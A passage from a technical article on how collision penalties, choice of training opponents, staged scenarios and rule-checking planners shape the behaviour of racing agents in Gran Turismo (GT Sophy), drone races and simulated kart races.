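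The new reward function still penalised contact that wasn't the agent's fault. This penalty had made the first agents timid, but Sony AI says that did not happen again because the agent had become better at driving near other cars and practised against better opponents. In the example above, greater skill lowers p, so the agent can become bolder under the same penalty. With a threshold of 10%, an agent that causes contact in 15% of its attempts should stay behind, while one that causes it in 5% should go.

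Part of the improvement came from changing what the agent could observe. An early version detected other cars with up to two dozen simulated rays that measured only distance. The rays left blind spots and did not directly show whether the car ahead was slowing down. The team then divided the surroundings into a grid, but this could hide one of two cars in the same cell, and the network's output could jump when a car crossed between cells. The final version used an ordered list of cars up to 60 metres ahead (75 at Sarthe) and 20 metres behind, with details such as position and velocity.

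Sony AI illustrates the result with a moment from the October match in which GT Sophy and an opponent are side by side on a straight. If GT Sophy's car is moved closer to the opponent, the critic still gives a high value to driving straight on, but the value of steering into the other car drops sharply. The team selected this single example, but it shows the distinction the designers wanted between racing close to a rival and causing a collision.

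### The July and October matches

Both matches pitted four GT Sophy cars against the same four human drivers on the same three tracks, with double points at Sarthe. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) gives enough of the results to reconstruct the scores:

| | July 2021, GT Sophy–humans | October 2021, GT Sophy–humans |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore together | 40–38 | 54–24 |
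| Sarthe | 30–48 | 50–28 |
| Total | 70–86 | 104–52 |

In July, GT Sophy won the first two races and lost the match at Sarthe. On the last lap there, one of its cars used the slipstream to pass Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place. Yamanaka attacked again on the next straight, and the logs show that GT Sophy braked and let him through. In Nature's peer review file, the team describes the July agent as timid around other cars.

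The new collision penalties probably contributed to this, since they gave the agent a reason to avoid a car alongside. But Sony AI traced the problem mainly to gaps in training. The agent had practised against opponents that could not catch up once they were behind, so it had little experience of being passed. It also slowed behind cars 40 to 80 metres ahead, too far to hit, because it had rarely met that situation either. One GT Sophy car set the fastest lap of the night while driving alone at the back after a spin.

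To fix the timidity, the team therefore did more than lower the penalty for contact. It replaced separate policies for driving alone and driving in traffic with a single policy. It also added practice at catching other cars, improved the opponents, and removed an input that indicated only whether any car was nearby.

The start at Sarthe remained difficult because all eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a chicane. Eight copies of GT Sophy might get through fairly smoothly, but races with humans always involved some bumping. The team tried many variations of the reward function before its test drivers accepted the agent's behaviour at the start. In October, GT Sophy used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started first collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to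 last before recovering to win the race.

GT Sophy was not clearly penalised less often for contact in October than in July. Sony AI counts two collision infractions and one warning for GT Sophy across the whole July match, and one infraction for the humans. Wurman and colleagues report that at Sarthe alone, the October race with the most incidents of the three, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact and the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

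With so few incidents, one different ruling would change the comparison, and the stewards' rulings were subjective. The counts show that GT Sophy raced within limits the stewards would tolerate, against drivers who also broke the rules, but not that it was cleaner than the humans or that the October agent was cleaner than the July one. The team told the referees that a single race was not statistically significant, but that the October agents consistently beat the July agents in internal tests.

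### Removing the penalties

Wurman and colleagues tested the penalties more directly by training agents without some of them. They compared the full October reward function with one that lacked the any-collision term and one that lacked every collision term. The resulting agents raced at Sarthe in teams of four against four copies of the October GT Sophy. Each result was an average over ten seven-lap races.

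The agents became notably more aggressive as the team removed more of the terms. Test drivers and stewards judged both altered versions much too unsportsmanlike. The scale on the results chart runs to 120 "questionable collisions", while the scale on a similar chart comparing agents trained against different opponents runs to 50.

The version without the any-collision term is the more informative of the two. It still penalised rear-ending opponents and unsporting collisions, so only contact outside those two categories went unpenalised. The result supports the team's explanation of the loopholes, that penalties aimed at fault were not enough without a penalty for any contact.

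"Questionable collisions" is an automatic measure, which the paper calls a rough indication of possible penalties. An agent could cause harm that the measure doesn't count, just as earlier agents had evaded handwritten rules. The human verdicts are therefore important, but they were subjective and came from the same small group of testers and stewards who had helped shape the agent.

The experiment also covered only one game and one track, Sarthe, where collisions were hardest to avoid. When a referee asked for eight to sixteen training runs for each variant in the paper's comparisons, the team replied that it could do only five, because each run tied up its equipment for more than ten days. The direction of the effect is probably reliable, since it appeared in both the measure and the human judges' assessments. How much aggression each term prevents is less certain and would depend on the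 weights, the track and the opponents.

### Later attempts

Ma and colleagues describe a newer GT Sophy reward function in which Sony AI still tries to assign fault for collisions. One term is a "complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault". If GT Sophy is at fault, the penalty is the square of the difference between the cars' velocities. This fault rule is more elaborate than the earlier one, but the designers also kept a second term, a constant penalty for any collision.

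*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that races in Gran Turismo 7 from camera images. Its training uses a simpler pair of contact penalties, neither of which depends on who is at fault. For any contact with an opponent, the agent receives a fixed penalty plus one proportional to the square of the difference in speed. The reward weights, which follow earlier Gran Turismo agents, are 6 for the fixed penalty, 0.5 for the speed-based penalty, 3 for gaining on opponents and 1 for progress.

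These weights allow us to roughly compare the penalty for a collision with the reward for a pass. If distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second, an agent that goes from 10 metres behind a rival to 10 metres ahead receives a passing reward of 3 × 20 = 60. A touch lasting one step at a speed difference of 5 metres per second brings a penalty of 6 + 0.5 × 25 = 18.5. The penalty for a one-step touch is smaller than this passing reward until the speed difference reaches about 10.4 metres per second, or 37 km/h.

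A light, brief touch that secures a place could therefore increase the agent's total reward, if it didn't slow the agent. The penalties and the agent's own lost progress probably work together to deter contact. An agent that spins and stands still for five seconds instead of travelling at 200 km/h loses about 278 metres of progress, which is 278 in reward at a weight of 1. The deterrent from lost progress depends on the risk to the agent's own car, so it is weakest for contact that harms only the rival.

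Lee and colleagues' agent consistently won from last place against 19 of the game's built-in opponents. On one track it outperformed a GT Sophy agent trained against the same opponents. Sony AI attributes this to the agent's ability to see which way other cars were pointing. GT Sophy lacked this information because it represented each car as a single point. A car's angle can show that it is about to turn in or has begun to slide, so better perception may prevent some contact that penalties alone would not.

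The same problem arises when language models write reward functions. All 200 generated functions that Ma and colleagues classified discouraged collisions in some form, and 59% included a reward for clean overtaking, given only when the agent passed without contact. With such a reward, an agent that shoves its way past another car earns less than it would for a clean pass. The designer must still decide how long before and after the pass to check for contact, or the agent can shove first and collect the reward a moment later.

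These functions needed human correction. When one of the researchers commented on the agents' behaviour after each round, all ten final agents stayed within set limits for time in contact with other cars and time off course. When a language model gave the comments instead, only three of ten did. In another test, the researchers adjusted the weights of a poor reward function until its scores on sample drives almost perfectly matched those of a good one. This close agreement did not guarantee similar behaviour after training, and the retrained agent finished higher but collided more.

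Sony AI has also begun to treat aggression as adjustable. In GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption*, the researcher Patrick MacAlpine says the team updated its reward functions to control aggression and overtaking. This suits a commercial game whose players range from beginners to experts. It also makes sense because no single weight on contact gives the right amount of aggression for every race.

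Outside Gran Turismo, designers have combined universal and targeted penalties in similar ways. In *Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing* (2022), learning agents that race karts receive a penalty for coming within a set distance of another kart. The penalty is larger if the sensor rays that detect the other kart point in directions that suggest a rear-end collision for which the agent would be at fault. Penalising closeness gives the agent an earlier warning than penalising contact, but it also discourages the legal side-by-side driving that close racing requires.

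For drones, a collision is more likely to end the race for both competitors. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises each drone in a collision between drones by a constant plus an amount proportional to its speed at impact. The penalty does not depend on fault, though a slow drone struck by a fast one would be penalised less. The training run ends after most of these collisions but continues after a random 10%, because real drones sometimes touch and keep flying.

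If a collision knocks both drones out of the race, the designers rank them by their progress just before the impact. The drone behind therefore can't gain a place by knocking out the leader. But a leader that is about to be overtaken would keep its place by colliding, so the penalty has to outweigh the benefit of keeping that place.

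## Choosing the opponents an agent trains against

Collision penalties determine how much reward an agent loses in a crash. The chance that a move ends in a crash depends on the other drivers, and the agent can learn that chance only from the opponents it trains against. Agents with the same reward function can therefore treat other drivers quite differently if they trained against different opponents.

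### One reward function, three sets of opponents

Sony AI measured this effect by training fifteen agents from scratch, five against each of three sets of opponents: only the game's built-in cars, earlier agents that were prone to cause accidents, and a curated mix of built-in cars and well-behaved earlier agents. The October 2021 version of GT Sophy had trained against the same curated mix. As in the tests of the collision penalties, each agent then raced in a team of four against the October GT Sophy at Sarthe. A team score of 19.5 meant a tie.

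The curated mix did best on both the team score and the automatic count of questionable collisions. Agents trained only against built-in cars had middling scores and caused many collisions. Agents trained against accident-prone opponents kept away from other cars and were not very competitive. Sony AI plotted the values without listing them, so the ordering is clearer than the size of the gaps.

In the earlier passing example, a clean pass gains 10 and any contact loses 90, so an agent should attempt a pass only when the chance of contact is below 10%. Suppose that a lunge down the inside leads to contact 2% of the time against a slow built-in car, but 20% of the time against an expert who defends the corner. An agent that has trained only against built-in cars will lunge at the expert too. Similarly, suppose that a pass on the straight leads to contact 30% of the time against a rival that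 swerves, but 3% of the time against one that holds its line. An agent that has trained only against swerving rivals will stay behind both. Sony AI calls this caution "learned helplessness", though it was a sensible response to the opponents those agents had trained against.

Mixing opponents helps only if the agent can tell them apart or their average behaviour is about right. GT Sophy's neural network had no memory, so it could not consider how a rival had behaved two corners earlier. If half the rivals in its training pool had a 2% chance of contact and the other half 30%, and they looked alike when the agent had to decide, it would learn the average of 16% and challenge none of them. Because the results were sensitive to the pool, Sony AI chose the opponents by hand.

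Lee and colleagues trained their camera-based agent for Gran Turismo 7 only against built-in cars. They varied the cars' engine power and weight by up to 25% either way, and the number of opponents from none to 19. These changes affect the rivals' speed, but probably not much about how they attack or defend. At Sarthe, the agent spent more time in contact with other cars than the human champion in the same test. Lee and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the game, which scatters the cars at the first corner, where most collisions happen. They also tested the agent only against built-in cars and left races against top humans to future work. Sony AI's experiment suggests that an agent trained this way might be too aggressive for top humans.

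### Why copies of the agent are not enough

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. This suits two-player games such as Go, where one side's loss is the other's gain. A strategy that does well against a perfect opponent does at least as well against a weaker one, because the weaker opponent's mistakes can only help.

In racing, a rival's mistake can hurt the car behind, as when a nervous driver brakes early. Wurman and colleagues found plain self-play inadequate partly for this reason. If a driver at 300 km/h brakes a tenth of a second early for a 100 km/h corner, the car covers 8.3 metres at 100 km/h instead of 300, which takes 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1. A rival following 0.2 seconds behind, or about 17 metres back, would run into it by braking at the usual point. Copies of the same agent brake in nearly the same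 place, so an agent that races only copies can follow much more closely than this and never learn that doing so is dangerous.

Older agents and slower built-in cars brake in different places, which is one reason to include them. But a pool of opponents can be too weak. GT Sophy was timid in July partly because it had practised against rivals that never caught up after it passed them. For the October match, Sony AI trained successively better agents, checked that they were well behaved, and added them to the pool. The team also began testing whether candidate agents braked when a rival attacked or slowed down behind a car about 60 metres ahead.

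Human testers still found situations that no artificial opponent had created. According to Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022), some agents timidly moved aside when a human lunged at them from a safe distance. The AI opponents had never made such empty threats, so the agents had not learned to ignore them.

The training opponents also affected which human weaknesses GT Sophy could exploit. Wurman and colleagues point out that it never learned to take advantage of human drivers' blind spots, because all its training opponents could see in every direction. It probably never learned to allow for blind spots either. This matters more now that GT Sophy races against the public. Sony AI and the game's developers made it a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7 in November 2023 and released GT Sophy 3.0 in December 2025.

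### Staging rare situations

Even good opponents don't create every situation an agent needs to practise. In a slingshot pass, a car gathers speed in the slipstream of the car ahead, then pulls out to overtake. The agent needs a rival directly ahead of it on a long straight to practise this, and that may happen only a few times in a race, or not at all. If that rival always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left. An agent can't reach some situations unless its opponents cooperate, which Wurman and colleagues call the exposure problem.

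They therefore worked with a retired Gran Turismo competitor to identify a few decisive situations on each track, and started the agent in randomised versions of them. At Sarthe these were starts with eight cars on the grid, slipstream passes against a single rival, and the final chicane in light traffic. In the slipstream scenarios, simple scripted controllers made the rival follow a chosen line, such as the left side of the track. The agent also practised ordinary driving for 150 seconds at a time, with zero, one, two, three or seven opponents nearby.

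At Sarthe, when the agent lost control during a test, the system also recorded the moment shortly before and started later practice runs from there.

The agent learned from random samples of its stored experience. If a run of samples contained few slipstream passes, the agent could lose that skill between one round of training and the next. The team kept each type of scenario in a separate table and drew a fixed share of every sample from each table.

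In races against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, these choices affected the average team score as follows:

| Training | Team score |
|---|---|
| Full training | 19.73 |
| Without scripted rivals | 19.41 |
| Without slipstream scenarios | 18.57 |
| Without slipstream scenarios, and with one table for all experience | 16.73 |

Separate tables made a larger difference than the slipstream scenarios. The scripted rivals hardly changed the score, although they may matter more against a human who deliberately defends one side. Even with full training, the agent's success in a slipstream test varied from round to round, so the team had to choose carefully which saved version to race.

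### A league of drones

Researchers at the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind used a more systematic mixture of opponents in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained racing drones by league-play, which adds a fixed pool of differently trained opponents to self-play. The 220-gram drones fly three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, at up to 22 metres per second. The main measure is race completion, the share of a race that a drone finishes before crashing.

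The reward at each step, of which there are 50 per second, has four parts:

R = 1.0 × (d − d′) − 0.005 × ‖ω‖ + R(rank) − R(proximity)

Here d and d′ are the distances to the next gate before and after the step, so the first part is a progress reward. The variable ω is the drone's rate of rotation, and penalising it encourages smooth flight. The other two parts are:

R(rank) = 0.01 × (N − rank + 1) / N

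R(proximity) = (0.01 × v + 1) × exp(−7 × (x − 0.1) / 0.1)

N is the number of drones, v is the drone's speed in metres per second, and x is the distance to the nearest rival in metres. Drones collide at 0.1 metres, and the proximity penalty applies only below 0.2 metres. At 15 metres per second, the proximity penalty is about 0.001 at the edge of that zone, 0.035 halfway to contact and 1.15 at contact. A collision that ends the run adds a further penalty of 1 plus a variable amount. This amount is proportional to the speed at impact for walls and other drones, with the same coefficient of 0.01 for other drones. For gates, it is proportional to the square of the drone's error in passing through the gate.

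During training, the agent faced an earlier version of itself 75% of the time. The researchers saved a version every 100 training rounds, about 55 in all, and chose the k-th with a probability proportional to k^0.9. By the end, the newest version was about 37 times as likely to be chosen as the oldest. Otherwise, the agent's opponents came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four had trained alone and flew as if nobody else were there. The other 16 came from various stages in the training of four agents that had learned together.

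At first the opponents were invisible and could not be hit, so the agent could learn to fly. The whole process took 200 million steps, or about 27 hours on one graphics card.

The researchers compared five training methods over 64,000 simulated four-drone races. They took four saved policies from each method, drew 1,000 line-ups from this pool, and ran each line-up from 64 sets of starting positions. Four of the methods differed mainly in the opponents that the agent met:

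| Training method | Opponents in training | Average lap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | None | 4.93 s | Failed to finish most races |
| Independent learning | Three agents learning at the same time | 5.02 s | Safer, but brittle against unfamiliar rivals |
| Self-play | Its own earlier versions | 5.06 s | About 80% race completion |
| League-play | Its own earlier versions and the fixed pool | 4.96 s | Highest race completion |

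The fifth method was league-play without the part of the network that handles any number of rivals in any order. Drones trained this way hit gates more often than they hit other drones.

Drones trained with league-play were faster and safer than those trained with self-play, so the extra safety did not come from flying more slowly. The researchers suggest that self-play gives drones too little experience of reckless rivals, and that the solo-trained policies supplied this experience. This seems to conflict with Sony AI's result, in which accident-prone opponents made agents timid. The proportion of reckless opponents may explain the difference. If the researchers sampled the fixed pool evenly, solo-trained policies made up only about 5% of the opponents. The drones' networks also had a memory, which might have helped the drones tell a reckless rival from a careful one.

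When agents are trained by independent learning, their ability to avoid collisions can depend on the particular partners they trained with. Four drones that had trained together almost never collided with each other, because they had settled on compatible racing lines. This arrangement carried over poorly to other opponents. When each drone raced copies of itself, race completion fell to about 60%.

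### What the safety figures measure

In a separate simulated test, each policy raced copies of itself in fields of one to eight drones. Crash rates averaged 77.99% for single-agent training and 23.30% for league-play. This is a relative reduction of about 70%, although the study describes it more cautiously as over 50%.

This test is especially hard on drones that trained alone. Identical copies choose the same racing line and start at equal distances from the first gate, where they collided with a probability of 85% in four-drone races. The 77.99% therefore partly reflects racing against clones, but solo-trained drones also did badly in the mixed races, so the weakness is real. League-play had limits too, as its race completion fell from about 90% with four drones, the number used in training, to 56% with eight.

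The mixed races have a different bias, which favours league-play. The rivals came from the same five training methods, two of which had also supplied the league's fixed pool, so the league-trained drones had already practised against similar opponents. A better test of performance against unfamiliar rivals would include policies trained in another laboratory with a different reward function.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also describes its drones as learning safe behaviour "without explicit safety constraints". This is true only in the narrow sense that no rule prevents a drone from flying close to a rival, since the reward function penalises both closeness and crashes. The researchers also varied the 0.01 coefficient that makes the penalties for flying close to a rival and for hitting one depend on the drone's speed. Higher values made the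 drones slower and safer. They settled on a value that kept race completion above 89%, so they chose the level of safety at least partly through the reward. Setting this coefficient to zero would still leave a proximity penalty and a fixed penalty of 1 for a crash, so the experiment cannot show how the drones would behave without those penalties.

The largest deterrent to hitting a rival is the future progress reward a drone loses if the crash ends its run. At 15 metres per second, a drone earns a progress reward of about 0.3 per step. With the study's discount factor of 0.985, its expected future progress reward totals about 0.3 / (1 − 0.985) = 20, while the penalty for hitting another drone is only about 1.15.

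The choice of opponents still affected how often the drones crashed. Crash rates differed widely between independent learning, self-play and league-play, although all three appear to have used the same reward function. Penalties gave the drones a reason to avoid rivals, which they learned to do by training against varied opponents.

### Nine races against one champion

The researchers then raced the league-trained drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion:

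| Races | Number of races | Drones' race completion | Schaepper's race completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53.33% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% |

Schaepper and the drone both finished every trial when flying alone. Their best single laps from a flying start were also close, at 5.10 seconds for the drone and 5.19 for Schaepper. The drones beat him in nearly every race, and he finished second only once, after two of them collided. Schaepper and a drone made contact only once, in a one-against-one race.

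The researchers concluded that humans take more risks when they are behind, while the drones keep the same safety margins wherever they are in the race. Schaepper broadly agreed, saying that falling behind early often forces a pilot into riskier flying.

Nine races with one pilot cannot establish this, and the two sides had different information. A motion-capture system gave the drones the position and velocity of every competitor, whereas Schaepper had only the view from his drone's camera. The study also reports no races between him and drones trained by the other methods, so the results can't show that league-play in particular made the drones safer around a human.

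Schaepper usually flew behind the drones, so the races seldom tested how the drones behave when following a human who slows down unexpectedly, the situation that had caused trouble for self-play in Gran Turismo.

The reward function may also explain the drones' steady margins. In a four-drone race, moving up one place adds 0.0025 per step, the same reward as 2.5 millimetres of progress. Even if the drone keeps the place indefinitely, the discounted total is only about 0.17. Hitting another drone reduces the total reward by about 21, so moving up for the place alone is worthwhile only if the risk of such a crash is below about 0.8%. A pass can be worth more if it gets the drone past a rival that is slowing it down, but being behind gives it almost no reason to take extra risks.

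### When only first place counts

Solo-trained drones crashed most often in the 64,000 races, but they also finished first most often. The researchers acknowledge that these drones might be the better choice in a winner-takes-all contest, and that league-play is better when scoring rewards consistent finishes.

The effect of scoring on a single pass is easy to calculate. Suppose that a car in second place takes the lead if its pass succeeds and finishes last if it crashes. Let P₁, P₂ and Pₗ be the points for first, second and last place. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is below

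(P₁ − P₂) / (P₁ − Pₗ)

For a race with eight cars, three ways of scoring give very different limits:

| Scoring | First, second, last | Highest crash risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each place | 8, 7, 1 | 14% |
| Sony's match against human players | 10, 8, 1 | 22% |
| Winner takes all | 1, 0, 0 | 100% |

The calculation leaves out penalties, damage and harm to the other car. It also shows that a competitor in last place has no position to lose. In a race between two drones, whoever is behind is already last. If only the finishing order mattered, Schaepper lost nothing by taking risks when he was behind in such a race, and his crashes may have resulted from sensible decisions.

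Rewarding an agent mostly for winning can undermine a careful choice of training opponents. But an agent trained to value survival may be too cautious for a contest in which second place is worthless.

### Two drones trained to win

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, used a reward much closer to winner-takes-all. They trained two 32-gram drones against each other, with separate policies, and kept the one that earned more reward. A drone receives 10 for passing a gate while leading, 5 for passing one while behind, and another 50 for completing a lap first. It loses 2 for a crash that ends the run, 0.1 for each step in contact, and a small amount for violent rotation. The reward has no term for speed or progress between gates.

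Each of the two tracks has six gate passages per lap. A drone that leads for a whole lap earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110, and one that follows earns 30. If we ignore discounting and the rotation penalty, a follower at the start of a lap should attempt a pass when

(1 − p) × 110 − 2p > 30

where p is the chance that the attempt ends in a crash. The limit is about 71%, compared with less than 1% for gaining a place in the Zurich league.

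The drones took more risks when they had a rival still in the race. On the more complex track, a drone reached 9.9 metres per second against a competitor but only 8.7 once the competitor had crashed. It passed the final gate at 8.3 metres per second with the competitor still racing and at 5.4 after the crash. Pasumarti and colleagues point out that the rewards for leading are guaranteed once the rival is out, so the surviving drone has no incentive to fly fast.

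The same incentive makes a rival's crash valuable. In one real-world race, the leading drone defended a narrow advantage by flying wide as it entered a gate, which forced the other drone outside and into the gate frame. Pasumarti and colleagues describe this as a learned blocking manoeuvre and evidence of strategy. In car racing, stewards might investigate a similar move as crowding a rival off the track. The drones' reward function penalised only the drone that crashed and had no term to discourage forcing a rival into a crash.

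Training against a rival also improved the drone's flying. Pasumarti and colleagues trained another drone alone with the same reward, and it completed none of its 50 three-lap runs on the complex track with obstacles. The drone trained against a rival learned to avoid the obstacles and won 91.17% of its simulated races, averaged across the tracks and opponents.

Crashes were much more common with unfamiliar opponents. In the simulated runs used to compare simulation with reality, the drone had no collisions. In simulated races on the simpler track without obstacles, it won 100% of races against one unfamiliar opponent but only 62% and 66% against two others. It often lost because the opponent hit it or flew erratically.

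In the real world, at least four of the drone's twelve races against drones trained by other methods ended with both drones crashing. Three of those were against the same opponent, which had adapted poorly to real flight and consistently lost to all the other drones. The drone crashed twice while clearly ahead of this opponent, and once as both rushed for a gate at the start.

These failures resemble those of the independent learners in Zurich, which were also safe with their training partners but much less safe with others. Pasumarti and colleagues expect that training with more variation and adapting during the race would help. The Zurich results suggest that adding differently trained opponents would also help, but neither study tested league-play with a reward given mainly for winning.

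## Writing racing rules as tests inside a planner

The drone that forced its rival into a gate frame broke no rule its designers had written down. They could have added a penalty for such moves and tuned its size, as GT Sophy's designers did for contact. An engineer building a planner can instead write the rule as a yes/no test on trajectories (the paths the cars would follow over the next few seconds) and have the planner reject any plan that fails.

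*Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing* applied this idea to simulated karts with a top speed of 15 metres per second. Each kart tries to minimise its own finishing time minus its rival's, subject to two rules borrowed from human racing.

One rule makes the following kart more responsible for avoiding a collision. A kart behind its rival must stay at least s₁ away, while a kart alongside or ahead need only stay a smaller distance s₀ away. The leader can therefore choose its line without accounting for the risk of being hit from behind.

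The other rule limits weaving. The track has parallel lanes, and a kart may change lane at most L times on any one straight. There is no limit in curves. A counter l, which must not exceed L on a straight, keeps track of the changes:

lₜ = lₜ₋₁ + 1 if the kart has just changed lane without entering or leaving a straight

lₜ = 0 otherwise

As written, this formula resets the counter whenever the kart stays in its lane for a single step. At 50 steps a second, a planner using it would be free to weave all the way down a straight without the counter ever passing 1. The accompanying text makes clear that the count should carry over until the straight ends, and the software may well have handled this correctly.

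### Two levels of planning

Most fast planning methods cannot use a counter like this. They improve a trajectory in small steps, following the gradient, which is the slope that shows which small changes make the trajectory better. If a small sideways shift keeps the kart in the same lane, the lane-change count stays the same and the gradient is zero. If the shift takes the kart across a lane boundary, the count jumps by one. Either way, the method has no useful gradient to follow towards a legal trajectory. Other methods can search over whole numbers, but the researchers thought them unlikely to manage the 25 to 50 updates a second that precise driving needs.

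They therefore split the problem in two. A high-level planner reduces the race to a series of discrete choices. Checkpoints divide the track, and at each one the planner chooses a lane and a range of speeds for the next. With eight checkpoints 15 metres apart, it plans 120 metres ahead.

The rules are easy to enforce in this simplified game. The planner rules out any move that would exceed the lane-change limit or put both karts in the same lane at a checkpoint at nearly the same time. The kart that reaches a checkpoint first also moves first, so the kart behind has the extra responsibility of choosing a move that avoids it.

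Once a second, the planner sends a new list of target lanes and speeds to a low-level controller, which steers, accelerates and brakes 50 times a second. One version of this controller was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching the targets and small penalties for breaking the original rules. The other repeatedly solved a simplified two-player game, using a linear approximation of how the karts move.

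### Legal plans and illegal driving

The researchers compared these two systems with three that had no high-level planner. Two of the three followed a fixed racing line, and the third was a policy that had to learn tactics as well as driving. Each pair of systems raced 100 times, half on the oval where the policies had trained and half on a more complex track. Adding up the results for the two tracks gives:

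| System | Wins in 400 races | At-fault collisions per race | Illegal lane changes per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with learned policy | 363 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Planner with optimising controller | 201 | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Fixed line with learned policy | 203 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Fixed line with optimising controller | 83 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Learned policy alone | 141 | 1.32 | 1.92 |

The planner with a learned policy won 91% of its races and made less than a tenth as many illegal lane changes as the policy that raced alone, even though that policy was also penalised for swerving. However, a learned policy that followed a fixed line made almost as few. A kart that never looks for another way past has little reason to change lane. The planner mainly helped by letting the kart try other lines, and so win many more races, without breaking the lane rule more often.

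The optimising controller made 1.14 illegal lane changes per race with the same planner, even though the planner had ruled out every illegal move. This happened because the kart kept moving while the planner worked. If the kart used up its last permitted lane change swerving to avoid a rival, the next plan, still based on the kart's earlier position, could include another lane change. The kart could therefore break the rule even though each plan was legal by itself.

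This controller followed its targets closely, passing an average of 0.45 metres from the target lane, so it swerved across the track whenever the plan changed. The learned policy passed an average of 1.26 metres away and smoothed out the changes, which the researchers attribute to the penalties in its reward function. The most successful system therefore needed both a test in the planner and penalties in the policy.

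*Hierarchical Control for Cooperative Teams in Competitive Autonomous Racing* (Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to races between teams of two. The planner with a learned policy still won the most races, 254 of 384, but its advantage in obeying the rules almost disappeared. It averaged 1.61 violations per race, counting both at-fault collisions and illegal lane changes, while the policy without a planner averaged 1.67. In the one-against-one races, the figures had been 0.81 and 3.23. Part of the reason may be that more karts create more emergencies that the current plan doesn't cover.

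### The one-motion and enough-space rules

*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives tests for two rules that protect an attacker from the defender. The one-motion rule lets a defender move sideways to block only once. The enough-space rule forbids a defender from closing the gap on a faster attacker who is already passing along the track's edge.

Both tests use a function called Block. Let d be a car's distance along the centre line and e its sideways position relative to that line, with A for the attacker and D for the defender. If w is the width of a car, then

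Block = 1 if dᴰ > dᴬ and |eᴰ − eᴬ| ≤ w

and Block = 0 otherwise. Block is therefore 1 when the defender is ahead and the cars overlap sideways, so that the attacker would run into the defender if it drove straight on.

The defender breaks the one-motion rule if there are four moments, t₁ < t₂ < t₃ < t₄, at which Block is 0, 1, 0 and 1. For example, suppose that the cars are 1.8 metres wide and drive in lanes one metre to either side of the centre line, with the defender ahead throughout:

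| Moment | Defender's position | Attacker's position | Sideways gap | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | −1 m | +1 m | 2 m | 0 |
| t₂ | +1 m | +1 m | 0 m | 1 |
| t₃ | +1 m | −1 m | 2 m | 0 |
| t₄ | −1 m | −1 m | 0 m | 1 |

The defender blocks the attacker's lane at t₂, which is legal. At t₃ the attacker has switched to the other lane, and the defender breaks the rule by following it at t₄. To stay legal, the defender would have to remain at +1 metre and leave the other lane open.

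A defender can break the enough-space rule with a single block. It does so if Block is 1 at some moment and, at an earlier moment, Block was 0 and both of these conditions held:

vᴬ − vᴰ > Δv

W/2 − |eᴬ| ≤ w

Here v is speed, W is the track width and Δv is a threshold, which Huang and colleagues set at 1.5 metres per second. The second condition means that the attacker's centre is within a car's width of the edge.

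Exact thresholds can produce odd results. The simulated track is 5.8 metres wide, so the attacker is protected only if its centre is at least 5.8/2 − 1.8 = 1.1 metres from the centre line. The lanes are one metre from that line, so with the published values, an attacker exactly in its lane is ten centimetres too close to the centre line to be protected.

The one-motion test has a more serious flaw, because it records when the cars overlap but not which of them moved. If the defender drives straight while the attacker weaves in and out behind it, Block can go 0, 1, 0, 1, and the test counts this as a violation by the defender. A defender can also evade the test by copying the attacker's moves so quickly that the cars always overlap, which keeps Block at 1 however often the defender swerves. Huang and colleagues report neither behaviour, but their cars have little opportunity for it because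 they choose a lane only three times in six seconds.

The rule for human drivers avoids both problems by counting the defender's own changes of direction. The FIA's 2026 guidelines also contain qualifications that the test lacks. A driver may be allowed extra moves to deny a slipstream to a car that is a safe distance behind, but once braking has started, a defender may change direction only to follow the racing line.

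### Searching over intentions

Gradient methods can't use these tests either, so Huang and colleagues also plan on two levels. At the upper level, each car chooses an intention, to drive either one metre left or one metre right of the centre line. The cars take turns choosing for three rounds, and each choice can depend on the earlier ones.

The planner explores this game with Monte Carlo tree search, which the kart planner also uses. It follows a promising sequence of choices as far as it has already explored, adds one untried choice, and finishes the game with random ones. It then scores the outcome for each car and updates the totals for the choices that led there. To decide which choice to follow next time, it picks the one with the highest value of

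Q/n + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the total score the choice has earned, n is the number of times the planner has tried it, N is the number of times the planner has reached that decision, and c is a constant. The first part favours choices that have scored well and the second favours choices that the planner has seldom tried. When the search ends, the planner selects the choice it has tried most often.

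With two cars, two lanes and three rounds, there are 2⁶ = 64 complete sequences, few enough to check one by one. Four cars with three lanes and six rounds would have 3²⁴, or about 280 billion. Huang and colleagues say this poor scaling is their method's main limitation.

To score a sequence, the planner works out where the cars would end up. At the lower level, it looks for trajectories that keep each car close to its chosen lanes and its top speed, while keeping the cars' centres at least 1.8 metres apart. It holds the defender's trajectory fixed while it finds the best one for the attacker, then does the reverse, and repeats until neither trajectory changes. The result is a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which neither car can do better by changing only its own trajectory while keeping clear of the other.

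The planner then applies the fairness tests to these trajectories and calculates the scores:

Attacker's score = 1.1 × pᴬ − pᴰ

Defender's score = 1.1 × pᴰ − pᴬ − 15 × V

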